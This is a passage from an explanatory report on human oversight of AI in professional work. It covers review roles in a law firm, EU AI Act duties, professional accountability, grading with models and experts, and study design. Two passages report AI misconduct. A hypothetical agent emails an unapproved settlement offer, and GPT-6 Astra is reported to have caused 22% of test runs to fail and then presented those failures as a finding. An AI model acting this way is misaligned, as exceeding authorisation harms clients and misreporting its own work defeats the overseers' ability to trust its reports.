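A firm that tracks only its output could notice the loss of skill too late. Catrinescu simulated a firm whose AI gradually takes over more of its work. In her baseline, the firm loses no output until 2032 and only 1.5% by 2035, but its capacity for work that the AI does not cover shrinks much faster, by 41% to 79% between 2035 and 2050. These numbers come from her assumptions, not from measurements, but the delay is plausible because the AI makes up for the missing skill on most tasks. She proposes giving juniors some of the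 work the AI cannot do and making them answerable for it, which would also give seniors someone to hand that work on to.

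## What oversight roles do people keep, and do they work?

A lawyer who has kept her skills can use them on a model's work only if her firm lets her review it. Human oversight is a person's assigned duty and power to review, correct or stop what a system does. The term covers several jobs, and a mistake that is easy to see in one can be invisible in another.

### One file, five roles

Suppose the junior lawyer's firm lets an agent handle the supplier claim. The agent reads the client's documents, works out the deadline, drafts the claim form and sends emails. But it counts the limitation period from the wrong date, so it gives a March deadline for a claim that expires in January. It also emails the supplier a settlement offer that the client never approved.

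| Role | What the person sees, and when | Power | The wrong deadline | The unapproved offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each output | Every memo, draft and email before it goes out | Reject or edit | Caught if she counts the months herself | Caught if she knows what the client agreed to |
| Watching and stopping | The agent's actions as they happen | Halt the agent | Probably missed | Caught if she reacts before the email goes |
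| Handling exceptions | Only what the agent flags as doubtful | Decide those points | Missed unless flagged | Missed unless flagged |
| Auditing samples | Some finished files, weeks later | Change the process, reopen files | Caught if she draws this file, perhaps too late | Caught after the supplier has read it |
| Signing as the accountable professional | The finished claim form | Refuse to sign | Caught only if she checks it | Not visible on the form |

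Approving every output gives the best chance of preventing both an email to the other side and a wrong deadline, but it takes the most time. Watching the model work is enough to catch mistakes that are obvious at a glance, such as the email. A wrong deadline is harder to spot because it looks like any other date. People who watch for rare events also soon start to miss them, as Mackworth's clock experiments showed.

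Handling exceptions takes little of the lawyer's time because she sees few files, but she depends on the agent to flag the uncertain ones. Auditors already have this problem with older tools that pick items out of existing data. *Generative machine learning in professional work and professional service firms* (Faulconbridge, Elmholdt and colleagues, 2026) points out that an accountant knows which transactions such a tool has marked as suspicious, but not why it marked them or which others it nearly marked.

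Sampling is a good way to find a mistake that the agent repeats, though it will probably miss an error in any one client's file. If the agent makes the same counting mistake in 20 of 1,000 files, a random sample of 50 has about a 65% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 150 has about a 96% chance. Once an auditor recognises the mistake in one file, they can have the firm search for the rest.

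The partner who signs off on a file has a strong reason to check it, but she learns nothing more about it by signing. Whether she catches any problems depends on what she does before she signs.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires companies that put "high-risk" systems on the market to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and bring the system to a safe halt with a "stop" button or something similar. These powers fit the roles of approving and watching. The Act requires two people to confirm a result separately only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, and it allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

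Article 14 also names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of this tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". On the evidence so far, awareness is a weak remedy, since training did not stop Skitka's students or the physicians in Pakistan from making such errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects two causes of the bias, the system's design and the setting in which people use it. It also argues that the awareness duty is hard to enforce. Even if a manual contains a warning, an inspector can hardly establish whether a tired reviewer had it in mind.

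Employers and other organisations that use a high-risk system also have duties, which the European Commission's *Article 26* page lists. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and support them. They must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months, which makes later sampling possible. Article 26 does not mention giving people time for oversight, though "support" could include it.

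None of this applies to the junior lawyer's memo. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) do not treat tools for the parties to a case and their lawyers as high-risk under the heading that covers courts. A tool that suggests relevant precedents to a judge from the facts of her case is likely to be high-risk, while one that only searches a database by keyword is not. The guidelines are not binding. The Commission presented them on 19 May 2026 and has no formal timetable for adopting them, according to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte.

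Under the draft, a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class simply by requiring a person to be involved, a point that matters well beyond courts. But the classification can depend on what the person does and in what order. For example, a judge who has already drafted her decision has formed her own view before a tool can influence it. A tool that then lists facts in the file that she has not addressed can be exempt, provided it does not suggest how to resolve them.

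Medical software comes under another part of the Act. An AI diagnostic tool generally counts as high-risk if EU law on medical devices requires an outside body to assess it. A general chatbot that a doctor consults is usually outside those rules, because its provider does not offer it as a medical device.

The oversight rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, credit scoring and the courts, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also softened a general duty on organisations, which must now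 take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure it.

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows an official "harmonised" standard can presume it complies with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, records that only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared. Providers therefore still lack an official standard for judging whether oversight is "effective".

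### What lawyers and doctors owe

Existing professional duties apply to work done with a model, and they fall mostly on the person who signs it. In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that she has made a reasonable inquiry into its facts and law. The rule makes no exception for text that a model wrote.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies lawyers' existing duties of competence, confidentiality, candour and supervision to generative tools. It is advisory, because the states set the binding rules. Under the opinion, the right amount of verification depends on the tool and the task, and for some work lawyers can check a sample instead of approving each output. In one example, a lawyer uses a legal tool to summarise a large set of contracts. If she has already tested the tool on a smaller set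 by reading those contracts herself, and found its summaries accurate, she need not read every contract in the large set.

The High Court of England and Wales was stricter about research in *Ayinde* (2025), a judgment on invented citations. Lawyers must check AI-assisted legal research against authoritative sources before relying on it, even when a colleague did the research. The court compared this duty with a lawyer's responsibility for a trainee's work. It also called on managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers to take practical measures, so the duty extends beyond the person who used the AI.

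Medical regulators take a similar position. Britain's General Medical Council advises that doctors remain responsible for the decisions they take when using AI. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, said in 2024 guidance that physicians are accountable for their use of AI and should be able to justify following its recommendations. This requirement is useful because physicians can't meet it just by saying that the system recommended a decision.

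These texts define who is accountable for a mistake much more clearly than they define the working conditions a person would need to prevent one. None of them limits how many memos or scans one reviewer may approve in a day.

### Green and Elish on misplaced blame

The policy scholar Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such rules rest on a false assumption. He surveyed 41 policies. Some banned decisions made solely by a machine, some stressed that officials may depart from its advice, and some required "meaningful" human involvement. His argument runs as follows:

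1. The policies rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's errors.
2. Experiments show that people do this badly. They follow wrong advice, override right advice, and often do no better when they see an explanation.
3. Oversight therefore removes much less of the danger than the policies assume.
4. Its presence still reassures the public, so agencies can adopt algorithms that they could not otherwise justify.
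5. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can point to the official who was supposed to catch it.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had described that last step in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, Elish argued, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, protecting the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which many people blamed on operator error. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. When ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disengaged and the crew had to fly by hand at an altitude where they had little practice doing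 so, the situation Bainbridge had warned about.

Green's second step is his most important, and later evidence supports a weaker version of it. Professionals such as the dermatology physicians do catch some of a generative model's errors, so their review is worth having, but a policy that relies on them to catch nearly all errors will often fail. Green was also writing about government decisions, such as whether to detain someone, where the person affected cannot choose another provider. A law firm's client can sometimes switch firms, though she rarely knows how carefully anyone read her memo.

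Sometimes the person blamed is at fault. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* were not a crumple zone, because they had every chance to check their citations. But a junior lawyer who must approve 100 memos a day and is blamed for a wrong deadline in one of them fits Elish's description well.

### Three replies

The most direct evidence against Green's finding that people lack certain abilities comes from better-designed review. People rejected most wrong verdicts when Warren and colleagues put the evidence on the same screen, and reliability ratings helped physicians, so those abilities depend partly on the screen, the evidence and the task. But neither design brought acceptance of wrong advice close to zero, and several other designs failed.

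Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public should then be able to review and approve the case. This proposal is valuable because it moves the burden of proof from the reviewer to the organisation that designed her job. A private firm has no voters, but an insurer, a large client or a regulator could ask for the same evidence. The main difficulty is cost. A ten-person law firm cannot afford to run a trial for each task, and the results would go out of date when the developer replaced the model. Professional bodies could run such tests once and share the results.

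Holding the deploying organisation liable works without anyone's prior approval. A firm has more reason to pay for checks if it must bear the whole loss from an error instead of leaving most of it to the client. The firm also sets the reviewer's workload, which she usually can't change. But a firm can respond to liability with paperwork. An article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies preparing for the AI Act tend to offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight and assume that is enough. Courts would do more good by asking how many files the person named on the chart had to review and how often she rejected one.

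Liability and institutional proof that reviewers catch errors work better together. A firm that expects to pay for missed errors has a reason to test whether its reviewers catch them, and the results would help a court decide whether the reviewer or the firm was at fault.

### How firms divide the work

Large audit firms say they keep a person in charge of every judgement. For the 2025 conference paper *AI Use in Auditing*, Seethamraju and Hecimovic interviewed 14 people about AI tools in general. Half were partners, and nearly all worked at audit firms. The firms used AI for narrow tasks, controlled how it was introduced and generally left its use optional. One partner wanted every process to include both an AI check and a manual one, because neither people nor AI would ever be completely accurate.

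Managers aren't entirely free to decline an available tool. They have to explain why they didn't use it, which the firms treat as feedback for improving it. Using the tool is easier because it apparently requires no such explanation, and the same partner spoke of a "mandate". In the interviews, senior people described their firms' policies, but nobody recorded how often the manual check took place or what it found.

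Faulconbridge and colleagues use a classification by the management scholar Ethan Mollick. "Just Me" tasks stay with the person, "Delegated" tasks go to the model and a person carefully checks the work, and "Automated" tasks go to the model with no check. Firms usually describe their use of AI as delegation. But the uses that Faulconbridge and colleagues list as predicted or on trial include chatbots that give clients tax guidance or steer them towards legal services. These tasks are automated unless a professional approves each reply before the client reads it.

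One law firm's chatbot also collects personal details that help a lawyer decide whether to take on the client. The lawyer still makes the decision, but what she knows depends partly on what the chatbot asks. If it never asks about letters from the other side, she may turn away someone with a good claim and have no way of noticing.

A task can also move from delegated towards automated without anyone deciding it should, as when Deloitte's staff treated their tool's citations as a matter of formatting.

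### Experts as orchestrators

The philosopher B. Scot Rousse and his co-author Massimo Scapini give a more hopeful account in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (2026). They propose that experts are becoming orchestrators, who direct AI, judge work they may not be able to do themselves and take responsibility for the result.

The main example is "Maya", an accountant at a restaurant chain with 15 years' experience. Her employer gave her three months to build a live revenue report in Power BI, a data-visualisation program she had never used. She first pasted in code from ChatGPT, but it did not work. She then asked ChatGPT to teach her the steps, got help from other professionals in a WhatsApp group, and compared every result with her Excel reports and the company's accounts. She noticed when Power BI returned figures for the whole fiscal year instead of the particular days she had asked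 for.

Maya was a novice at coding, but she could judge the output because she knew independently what the revenue should be. She could spot a wrong total without reading the code. This check would not expose a password left in the code, or a formula that gave correct totals until the chain opened a restaurant in the middle of a month.

The proposal therefore works best where checking a result takes much less knowledge than producing it. A contract lawyer who asks a model for a memo on foreign tax has no independent record to compare it with. She can confirm that the cited statute exists, but she can't tell whether a specialist would have started from a different one. Like the two designers in Ma and colleagues' experiment, she could finish the task without understanding what she had made.

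Maya's story is also a single success, from a consulting engagement that one of the two writers led, so it cannot show how often people in her position fail. Rousse and Scapini concede that the orchestrator's role is "institutionally fragile", because AI may remove the junior jobs in which people have acquired the judgement it requires. They propose protected jobs for novices, with real but limited assignments, regular review by a mentor and a shared library of AI failures. These ideas are sensible but have no results yet.

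Their account of responsibility is more convincing than their account of detection. They argue that someone who delivers a piece of work promises to stand behind it, repair it if it fails and make amends. A lawyer can keep that promise even for a mistake she could not have found, by admitting it and compensating the client. Having someone to complain to is valuable to the client, but she still loses her claim if the deadline was wrong.

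### When an agent does the whole task

Longer tasks leave fewer natural points for review. A lawyer using a chat window sees each answer before she asks the next question. An agent may take 50 steps before it returns a memo, a draft claim and a bundle of documents. If each step is right 99.5% of the time and nothing corrects the errors, about 78% of runs will have no errors. A mistake may have occurred several steps before the text she is reviewing, as when the agent chooses the wrong starting date and then does everything else correctly.

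Approving all 50 steps would cancel most of the time saved, and she would soon be approving them without reading them. It would be better for the agent to stop for her approval at two kinds of step: actions she cannot undo, such as filing a document, paying money or writing to the other side, and conclusions on which much later work depends. Actions of the first kind need approval beforehand because a stop button doesn't help once the supplier has read the settlement offer. For the second kind, the agent could show her the deadline, with the starting date and the documents behind it, before it drafts anything. She could then check one date in a few minutes instead of having to find it in 60 finished pages.

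Under its draft guidelines, the European Commission would treat linked components as a single system if they serve a high-risk purpose together, so a provider could not avoid the high-risk rules by splitting an agent into parts. Viewed separately, each part may look like harmless preparation even when the joint output largely settles the decision.

Firms can also have other models review an agent's work, which changes the work left for people. Suppose a lawyer spends 12 minutes on each of 1,000 files and catches 60% of the 50 errors in them.

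| | Lawyer alone | Model reviewer, then lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that reach the lawyer | 50 | 10, if the model catches 80% |
| Errors she catches | 30 (60%) | 3 (30%, because the rest are rarer and harder) |
| Errors left at the end | 20 | 7 |
| Cost of her time per error caught, at $200 an hour | $1,333 | $13,333 |

Adding the model improves the work but makes the lawyer's review much less productive. If each error costs $5,000, having her read all 1,000 files now costs more than it saves. The firm should instead have her read the riskiest files and a random sample of those the model has passed, so that the firm learns what the model misses.

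The calculation depends on the 80%, and a reviewing model may fall far short of that on some kinds of error. In the study by Barres and colleagues, the models that reviewed agents' work mostly missed failures of discretion, such as unauthorised offers. A firm could reasonably let a model check arithmetic and citations after testing it on them, but it has much less reason to let a model decide whether the client has agreed to settle.

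### More than a signature

A reviewer needs time, information, competence and authority. A lawyer who spends 12 minutes on each memo can check 40 in an eight-hour day. If the firm gives her 120, she has four minutes for each and no time to read the court decisions.

To oversee a model's work, people need to see the evidence as well as the output. At Three Mile Island, a light showed operators the signal sent to a valve, but they needed to know the valve's position. Similarly, a lawyer who receives only an agent's memo can't tell from it that the agent overlooked a letter.

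She also needs enough knowledge to recognise a fault, or a test like Maya's that exposes it, and the freedom to act on what she finds. A junior lawyer who must ask the partner's permission to delay a filing, and expects him to be annoyed, has less authority than her job description suggests. The firm could depart from the audit firms' arrangement by asking for a sentence of explanation from anyone who approves a high-stakes output, not only from anyone who rejects one.

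Meeting one of these requirements does not make up for missing another. A partner may have the competence and authority to stop a bad claim but only three minutes to review it. Her junior may have the whole file and an afternoon to read it, but no authority to reject the claim. They can share the role if the junior checks the deadline against the documents and the partner agrees in advance not to sign without that check.

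A reviewer's rejection rate gives a first hint of whether human review works. If she has approved 2,000 memos in a row, either the model has been nearly perfect or she has stopped checking, and planting a few errors would help to tell which. Where a firm cannot give anyone the time or evidence to check a file, it should record the file as unreviewed, so that the client and the insurer know the signature doesn't mean someone checked the work.

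## How is the quality of joint work measured?

A firm can check whether its reviewers are paying attention by counting the memos they reject and planting a few errors. These checks don't measure whether the finished memos are good, whether the firm's lawyers are getting better or worse at law, or how the firm would cope if it lost the model. Each of these needs its own measurement because one can improve while another gets worse.

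### Three things that can move apart

Riva and colleagues distinguish three objects of assessment: what a person and a model achieve together, what the person can do unassisted, and what the organisation as a whole knows and can pass on. An imaginary law firm might get these results:

| Object | Test | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer plus model | Deadlines right in finished memos | 90% | 96% |
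| Lawyer alone | Deadlines juniors get right without the model | 70% | 60% |
| The firm | Files that a lawyer new to the case can take over within a day | 80% | 65% |

Clients see only the first row, which is improving. The second row is falling because juniors no longer count the months themselves. The third is falling because lawyers now keep their reasoning in private chats instead of in file notes, so it disappears when they leave.

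A firm's capacity can also rise before any junior has learned anything, for example if the seniors write down every event that restarts a limitation period and the firm adds the list to its tool. The customer-support firm did something similar when its assistant learned from the best agents' replies.

The organisation's capacity is the hardest of the three to measure. Riva and colleagues suggest checking whether knowledge moves between teams, whether it survives staff turnover, and how well teams recover during an outage. They predict that teams will lose more in an outage if a shared tool has replaced their practice or their documentation. This prediction is plausible but untested, and they concede that researchers have mostly inferred effects on organisations from studies of individuals.

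### Grading work that has no answer key

A deadline in the memo is either right or wrong, but the rest of the memo has no answer key. Researchers usually give expert raters a rubric, which lists the qualities that matter and defines each score. In Autor's registered plan for the patent-lawyer experiment, raters score each draft from 1 to 5 on legal strength, technical accuracy, "strategic ambiguity", completeness and clarity. The raters have to be experts to judge qualities such as strategic ambiguity, because vague wording is a fault in most documents but can keep a patent's protection broad.

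A rubric has to score correctness separately from polish. The Boston consultants' wrong answers read well, so a single overall mark could have rewarded them. Ma and colleagues scored each data-science notebook's completeness separately from its validity. This let them see that some finished notebooks made worthless predictions.

Raters should also not know who used AI, because they may mark work up or down for it. Hiding this is harder than in the MYCIN trial, since many readers recognise a model's prose. Researchers can put all the work into one format, as the MYCIN team did, and ask raters afterwards to guess which pieces involved AI. If they guess much better than chance, the blinding has failed.

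At least two raters should score each piece independently, and the simplest check on them is how often they agree. Suppose two partners each pass or fail the same 100 memos:

| | Second partner passes | Second partner fails |
|---|---|---|
| First partner passes | 80 | 5 |
| First partner fails | 5 | 10 |

They agree on 90 memos, which sounds excellent. But each passes 85% of memos, and two people who did that at random would agree on 74.5% of them (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15). Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

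kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement, so the partners are about 61% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The main problem shown in the table is that the second partner passed five of the 15 memos that the first one failed. If each had passed half the memos, 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80, so it is unwise to compare kappas between sets of work with very different pass rates.

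A high kappa doesn't establish that the raters are right. Two partners who like fluent prose may both give a high rating to a well-written memo that has the wrong deadline.

### GDPval and the employee's standard

Experts often find it easier to choose the better of two documents than to score either one. OpenAI built its benchmark *GDPval* on such comparisons (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). An expert in the relevant occupation compares two pieces of work, picks one and justifies the choice in writing. The tasks cover 44 occupations across the nine largest sectors of the US economy and are drawn from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. OpenAI has published 220 of the 1,320 tasks.

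The main score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work beats or ties a human expert's. CoinGeek reported the first results, and OpenAI published the later ones when it released GPT-5.5.

| Model | Results published | Wins or ties against experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | September 2025 | 38.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 80.3% |
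| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% |

Models improved greatly in seven months. But a score of 50% does not mean that a model equals the experts, because the score counts ties as well as wins. Two equally good workers who tied in 20% of comparisons and each won 40% would each score 60%. GPT-5.5 lost about 15% of its comparisons, and the score doesn't show whether those losses were narrow or disastrous.

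Later results are harder to relate to human work. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) instead gave ratings from a variant called GDPval-AA v2. These use the Elo scale from chess, which turns wins and losses into a rating. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,748 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,494. By the standard Elo formula, Sol would win about 81% of comparisons with GPT-5.5, and Claude Fable 5, at 1,760, would win about 52% of comparisons with Sol. The published list contains only models, so it doesn't show how any of them compares with a professional. In October, EconoTimes (2026) reported that OpenAI had given no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra.

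A model can also beat its rivals, or even most experts, and still produce work that an employer would send back. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks that staff at the research organisation Epoch AI do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They graded the work on the rubric items they would expect a human employee to meet. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on average, but Epoch would have rejected or returned the work on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit for the models it was testing so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models.

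In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the test with newer models in November, and none of the six met the employee standard. These results probably somewhat understate how good models are across all of Epoch's work, because the researchers had removed a basic charting task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably.

The 85% and 65% figures are compatible because GDPval's tasks are self-contained, while Epoch's require a model to gather context. Epoch also judges whether the whole piece is usable, which is a much harder test. For example, if a report has 20 requirements and a model has an independent 95% chance of meeting each one, it meets all 20 only 36% of the time.

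OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) reports that business use of the company's strongest models grew faster in departments where GDPval scores had risen more. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) gives the correlation as 0.34 across 19 departments. With so few departments, the margin of error runs from slightly below zero to about 0.7. Growing use is also weak evidence of quality, since people can rely more on a tool when they don't notice its mistakes.

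GDPval compares a model working alone with an expert working alone. To measure joint work, expert graders would have to judge a third response to each task, written by a professional with the model's help.

### Models as graders

Expert raters are slow and expensive, so many developers have a model grade the work. *Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works for patents. Models and a skilled human drafter wrote more than 100 drafts from ten scientific reports. A separate model scored each draft five times on five qualities, from 1 to 10. A patent attorney then scored 22 of the drafts independently.

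| Quality | Correlation with the attorney | Model's average score minus the attorney's |
|---|---|---|
| Figures | 0.83 | +2.61 |
| Disclosure (how fully the draft describes the invention) | 0.62 | +3.41 |
| Readiness to file | 0.21 | +1.57 |
| Strength of the claims | 0.10 | +0.06 |
| Resilience to a patent examiner's objections | 0.04 | +1.58 |
| Overall | 0.72 | +1.85 |

The overall correlation of 0.72 comes mostly from figures and disclosure. On the claims, the model's ranking of the drafts was almost unrelated to the attorney's, so the overall correlation doesn't show that the model can replace the attorney.

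The low correlation for claims needs careful interpretation, however. The two sets of scores differed by only 0.32 points on average, so the drafts' claims were probably all of similar strength, which would make a low correlation unsurprising because there was little to rank. With 22 drafts, the true correlation could also be as high as 0.5. The model failed more clearly on resilience. It scored practically every draft too high, by different amounts, and its scores did not track the attorney's ranking.

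Only one attorney took part. A second attorney's judgments about claims might have differed from the first's almost as much as the model's did. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the gap is due to the model's errors.

Most of the AI-written drafts scored higher than the human drafter's, especially on disclosure and figures. The model's scores also exceeded the attorney's by the most on those two qualities. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that the AI drafts were better, unless the model's scores for the human drafts exceeded the attorney's by as much.

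The researchers also used the grading model's criticism to improve the drafts. GPT-5.6 Sol on its fastest setting scored 5.43 at first. After four rounds, it scored 6.71 with the criticism and 6.33 when the researchers simply asked it to improve its work. On a much slower setting without the criticism, it scored 6.73. Feedback seems to substitute for long reasoning with less computation, but the same model wrote the criticism and awarded the marks. Koike-Akino and colleagues warn that some of the gain may come from learning what that model scores highly. A firm that rewards its lawyers for a model's score would have the same problem.

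Grading models have other biases that researchers have known about for several years. Koike-Akino and colleagues note that a grader may favour an answer because of its position in a pair, because it is longer, or because it resembles the grader's own text. The last bias could have affected the *CollabSkill* experiment, in which two of the five competing agents also scored the finished products. Showing each pair in both orders deals with position bias, and using a panel of different models can reduce the preference for text like the grader's own.

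A panel of grading models won't catch faults that all of them miss, such as the unauthorised offers they approved in the simulated companies. A firm should therefore compare a grading model's judgements with those of its own experts on each quality separately, and use the model only for the qualities where they agree. It should repeat the comparison whenever it changes the grader or the model that writes the drafts.

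### Samples, planted errors and logs

Researchers grade every piece of work in a study, but a busy firm can grade only a sample, which has to be random. If lawyers choose which memos to submit, or an auditor reads only those that clients complained about, the results are a poor guide to the quality of the rest.

A sample with no errors only puts an upper limit on the error rate. Suppose an auditor reads 300 randomly chosen memos and finds no serious error. If 1% of all memos had one, the chance of drawing 300 clean memos would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. So at 95% confidence, the auditor can rule out only rates above about 1%. A firm that produces 10,000 memos a year could still be sending out 100 with serious errors.

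For other sample sizes, statisticians divide 3 by the number of clean items to estimate the highest plausible error rate. If 50 memos are all clean, the error rate could still be as high as about 6%. Ruling out rates above 0.1% takes 3,000 clean memos.

This calculation assumes that the auditor notices every serious error she reads. If she catches only 60%, the same 300 memos are compatible with a true rate of about 1.7%. The firm can estimate her catch rate by planting errors.

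1. The firm puts 40 known errors into memos before review, and the reviewers catch 24 of them, or 60%.
2. In the same period, they find 30 real errors in 1,000 memos.
3. If they catch real errors at the same rate, the memos contained about 50 (30 ÷ 0.6), and 20 got through.

With only 40 planted errors, the true catch rate could be between about 45% and 75%, so the reviewers may have missed as few as 10 real errors or as many as 37. The estimate also depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones. Invented cases are easy to plant, but they are also easy to find. If the model's usual fault is to overlook a letter in the client's file, a test made of invented cases will make the reviewers look better than they are. The firm should base its planted errors on mistakes it has actually found.

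A firm can use logs of edits to check whether reviewers improve the work. It can take a random set of memos that reviewers changed and ask another lawyer to compare the model's draft with the edited version, without knowing which is which. If she prefers the edited version about half the time, the edits add nothing on average, however many there are. The same comparison would also identify a reviewer who turns right answers into wrong ones.

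Logs also preserve information missing from the final text. Riva and colleagues point out that a good strategy paper may come from long exploration or from accepting the model's first reply. They recommend asking in reviews which alternatives people discarded, but without turning the process into surveillance. Avoiding surveillance is also sensible for practical reasons, because a lawyer who knows that the firm counts her edits can easily make more.

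### Why asking people is not enough

The simplest way to measure joint work is to ask people how much the model helps. The best-known evidence against relying on their answers is a 2025 trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. The developers mostly used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. According to Ma and colleagues' summary, they believed that AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 20% slower.

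The slowdown finding is out of date, because the tools dated from early 2025 and models have since become far better at programming. METR began a follow-up later that year, and in February 2026 it reported signs that AI was now speeding developers up. But it considered the estimate unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others withheld tasks they did not want to risk having to do without it. If those were the tasks where AI helps most, the trial underestimated the gain.

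The gap between perceived and measured speed is the more lasting result, though data from 16 developers can't establish how large it is in other work. The result doesn't imply that people always overestimate their gains. A manager who hears "20% faster" can't tell from that whether the work actually slowed down or sped up by much more.

People also misjudge how they use a model. Ma and colleagues found that participants' stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed in the task. What they actually delegated was closely related to how much they finished and how well they understood it. Questionnaires are still the right way to learn whether people like a tool.

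Even careful trials can mix strong and weak measures. In Autor's plan, blinded experts judge the quality of the patent drafts, but the lawyers report their own time. Any findings about speed therefore deserve less trust than those about quality.

### Sameness across many users

Some faults don't appear in any single piece of work. Suppose ten lawyers each propose a strategy for the supplier claim, and the partner picks the best. Without a model, the proposals average 6 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 1. With a model, they average 6.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the scores follow a normal curve, the best of the ten will score about 7.5 without the model and 7.3 with it, so the partner ends up with a slightly worse strategy even though the average proposal has improved.

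Riva and colleagues describe an experiment in which Doshi and Hauser had 293 people write short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4, and 600 others judge the results. The stories with AI ideas were rated more creative individually but were more alike. Even in the experiment that rewarded originality, writers with AI produced less varied texts than writers without it.

Something similar may be happening in science. Hao and colleagues studied 41.3 million papers and found that scientists who adopted AI tools published more and were cited more, while AI-assisted research as a whole narrowed towards topics with plenty of data. The study is observational and covers several generations of AI, so it can't isolate the effect of chatbots.

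To detect a loss of variety, a firm has to compare outputs with each other. It could take 50 memos written with a model on similar disputes, count the distinct arguments or measure how similar the texts are, and do the same for 50 memos written without a model. The comparison is only worth making where variety is useful. A firm's lawyers should agree on when a claim expires, but if they all make the same argument, the firm is easier to argue against and may never discover a better one.

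### A minimal study

A firm or researcher who wants to know whether a model improves a kind of work needs four measurements.

1. **Person alone.** Randomly chosen professionals do the tasks with their usual tools but no model.
2. **Model alone.** The model does the same tasks from instructions that an ordinary professional wrote, with access to the same files.
3. **Both together.** The remaining professionals do the tasks with the model.
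4. **Delayed unassisted test.** Some months later, both groups of professionals do new tasks without the model.

Two raters who don't know which work is which score everything on the same rubric. The comparisons then answer different questions:

| Comparison | Question |
|---|---|
| Both together, against person alone | Does the model help? |
| Both together, against the better of the two alone | Is there complementarity? |
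| Delayed test, people who had the model against people who did not | Has using the model changed what people can do without it? |

Most well-known studies lack at least one of these measurements. GDPval tested people and models separately but not together. The Boston experiment did not collect answers from GPT-4 alone. The 2024 diagnostic trial by Goh and colleagues included all three conditions but no later test.

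The third comparison works only if the people without the model go without it for months, and METR's experience suggests many will refuse. A firm could instead give everyone the model for most work and randomly choose which kinds of task each lawyer does without it. It should fix the list of tasks before making that choice, so that nobody can hold back the awkward ones.

The study also needs enough people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, it needs roughly 16/d² people in each group, which is 64 for a difference of 0.5 and about 180 for 0.3. Few firms have that many lawyers doing similar work, so several firms would have to pool their results. Having each lawyer do many tasks also helps, because each person's score then depends less on luck.

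None of the four measurements covers the firm's capacity to work without the model. To test this, the firm could switch off the model for a day, give lawyers a random sample of files they have never seen, and record how many of the files they can take over.
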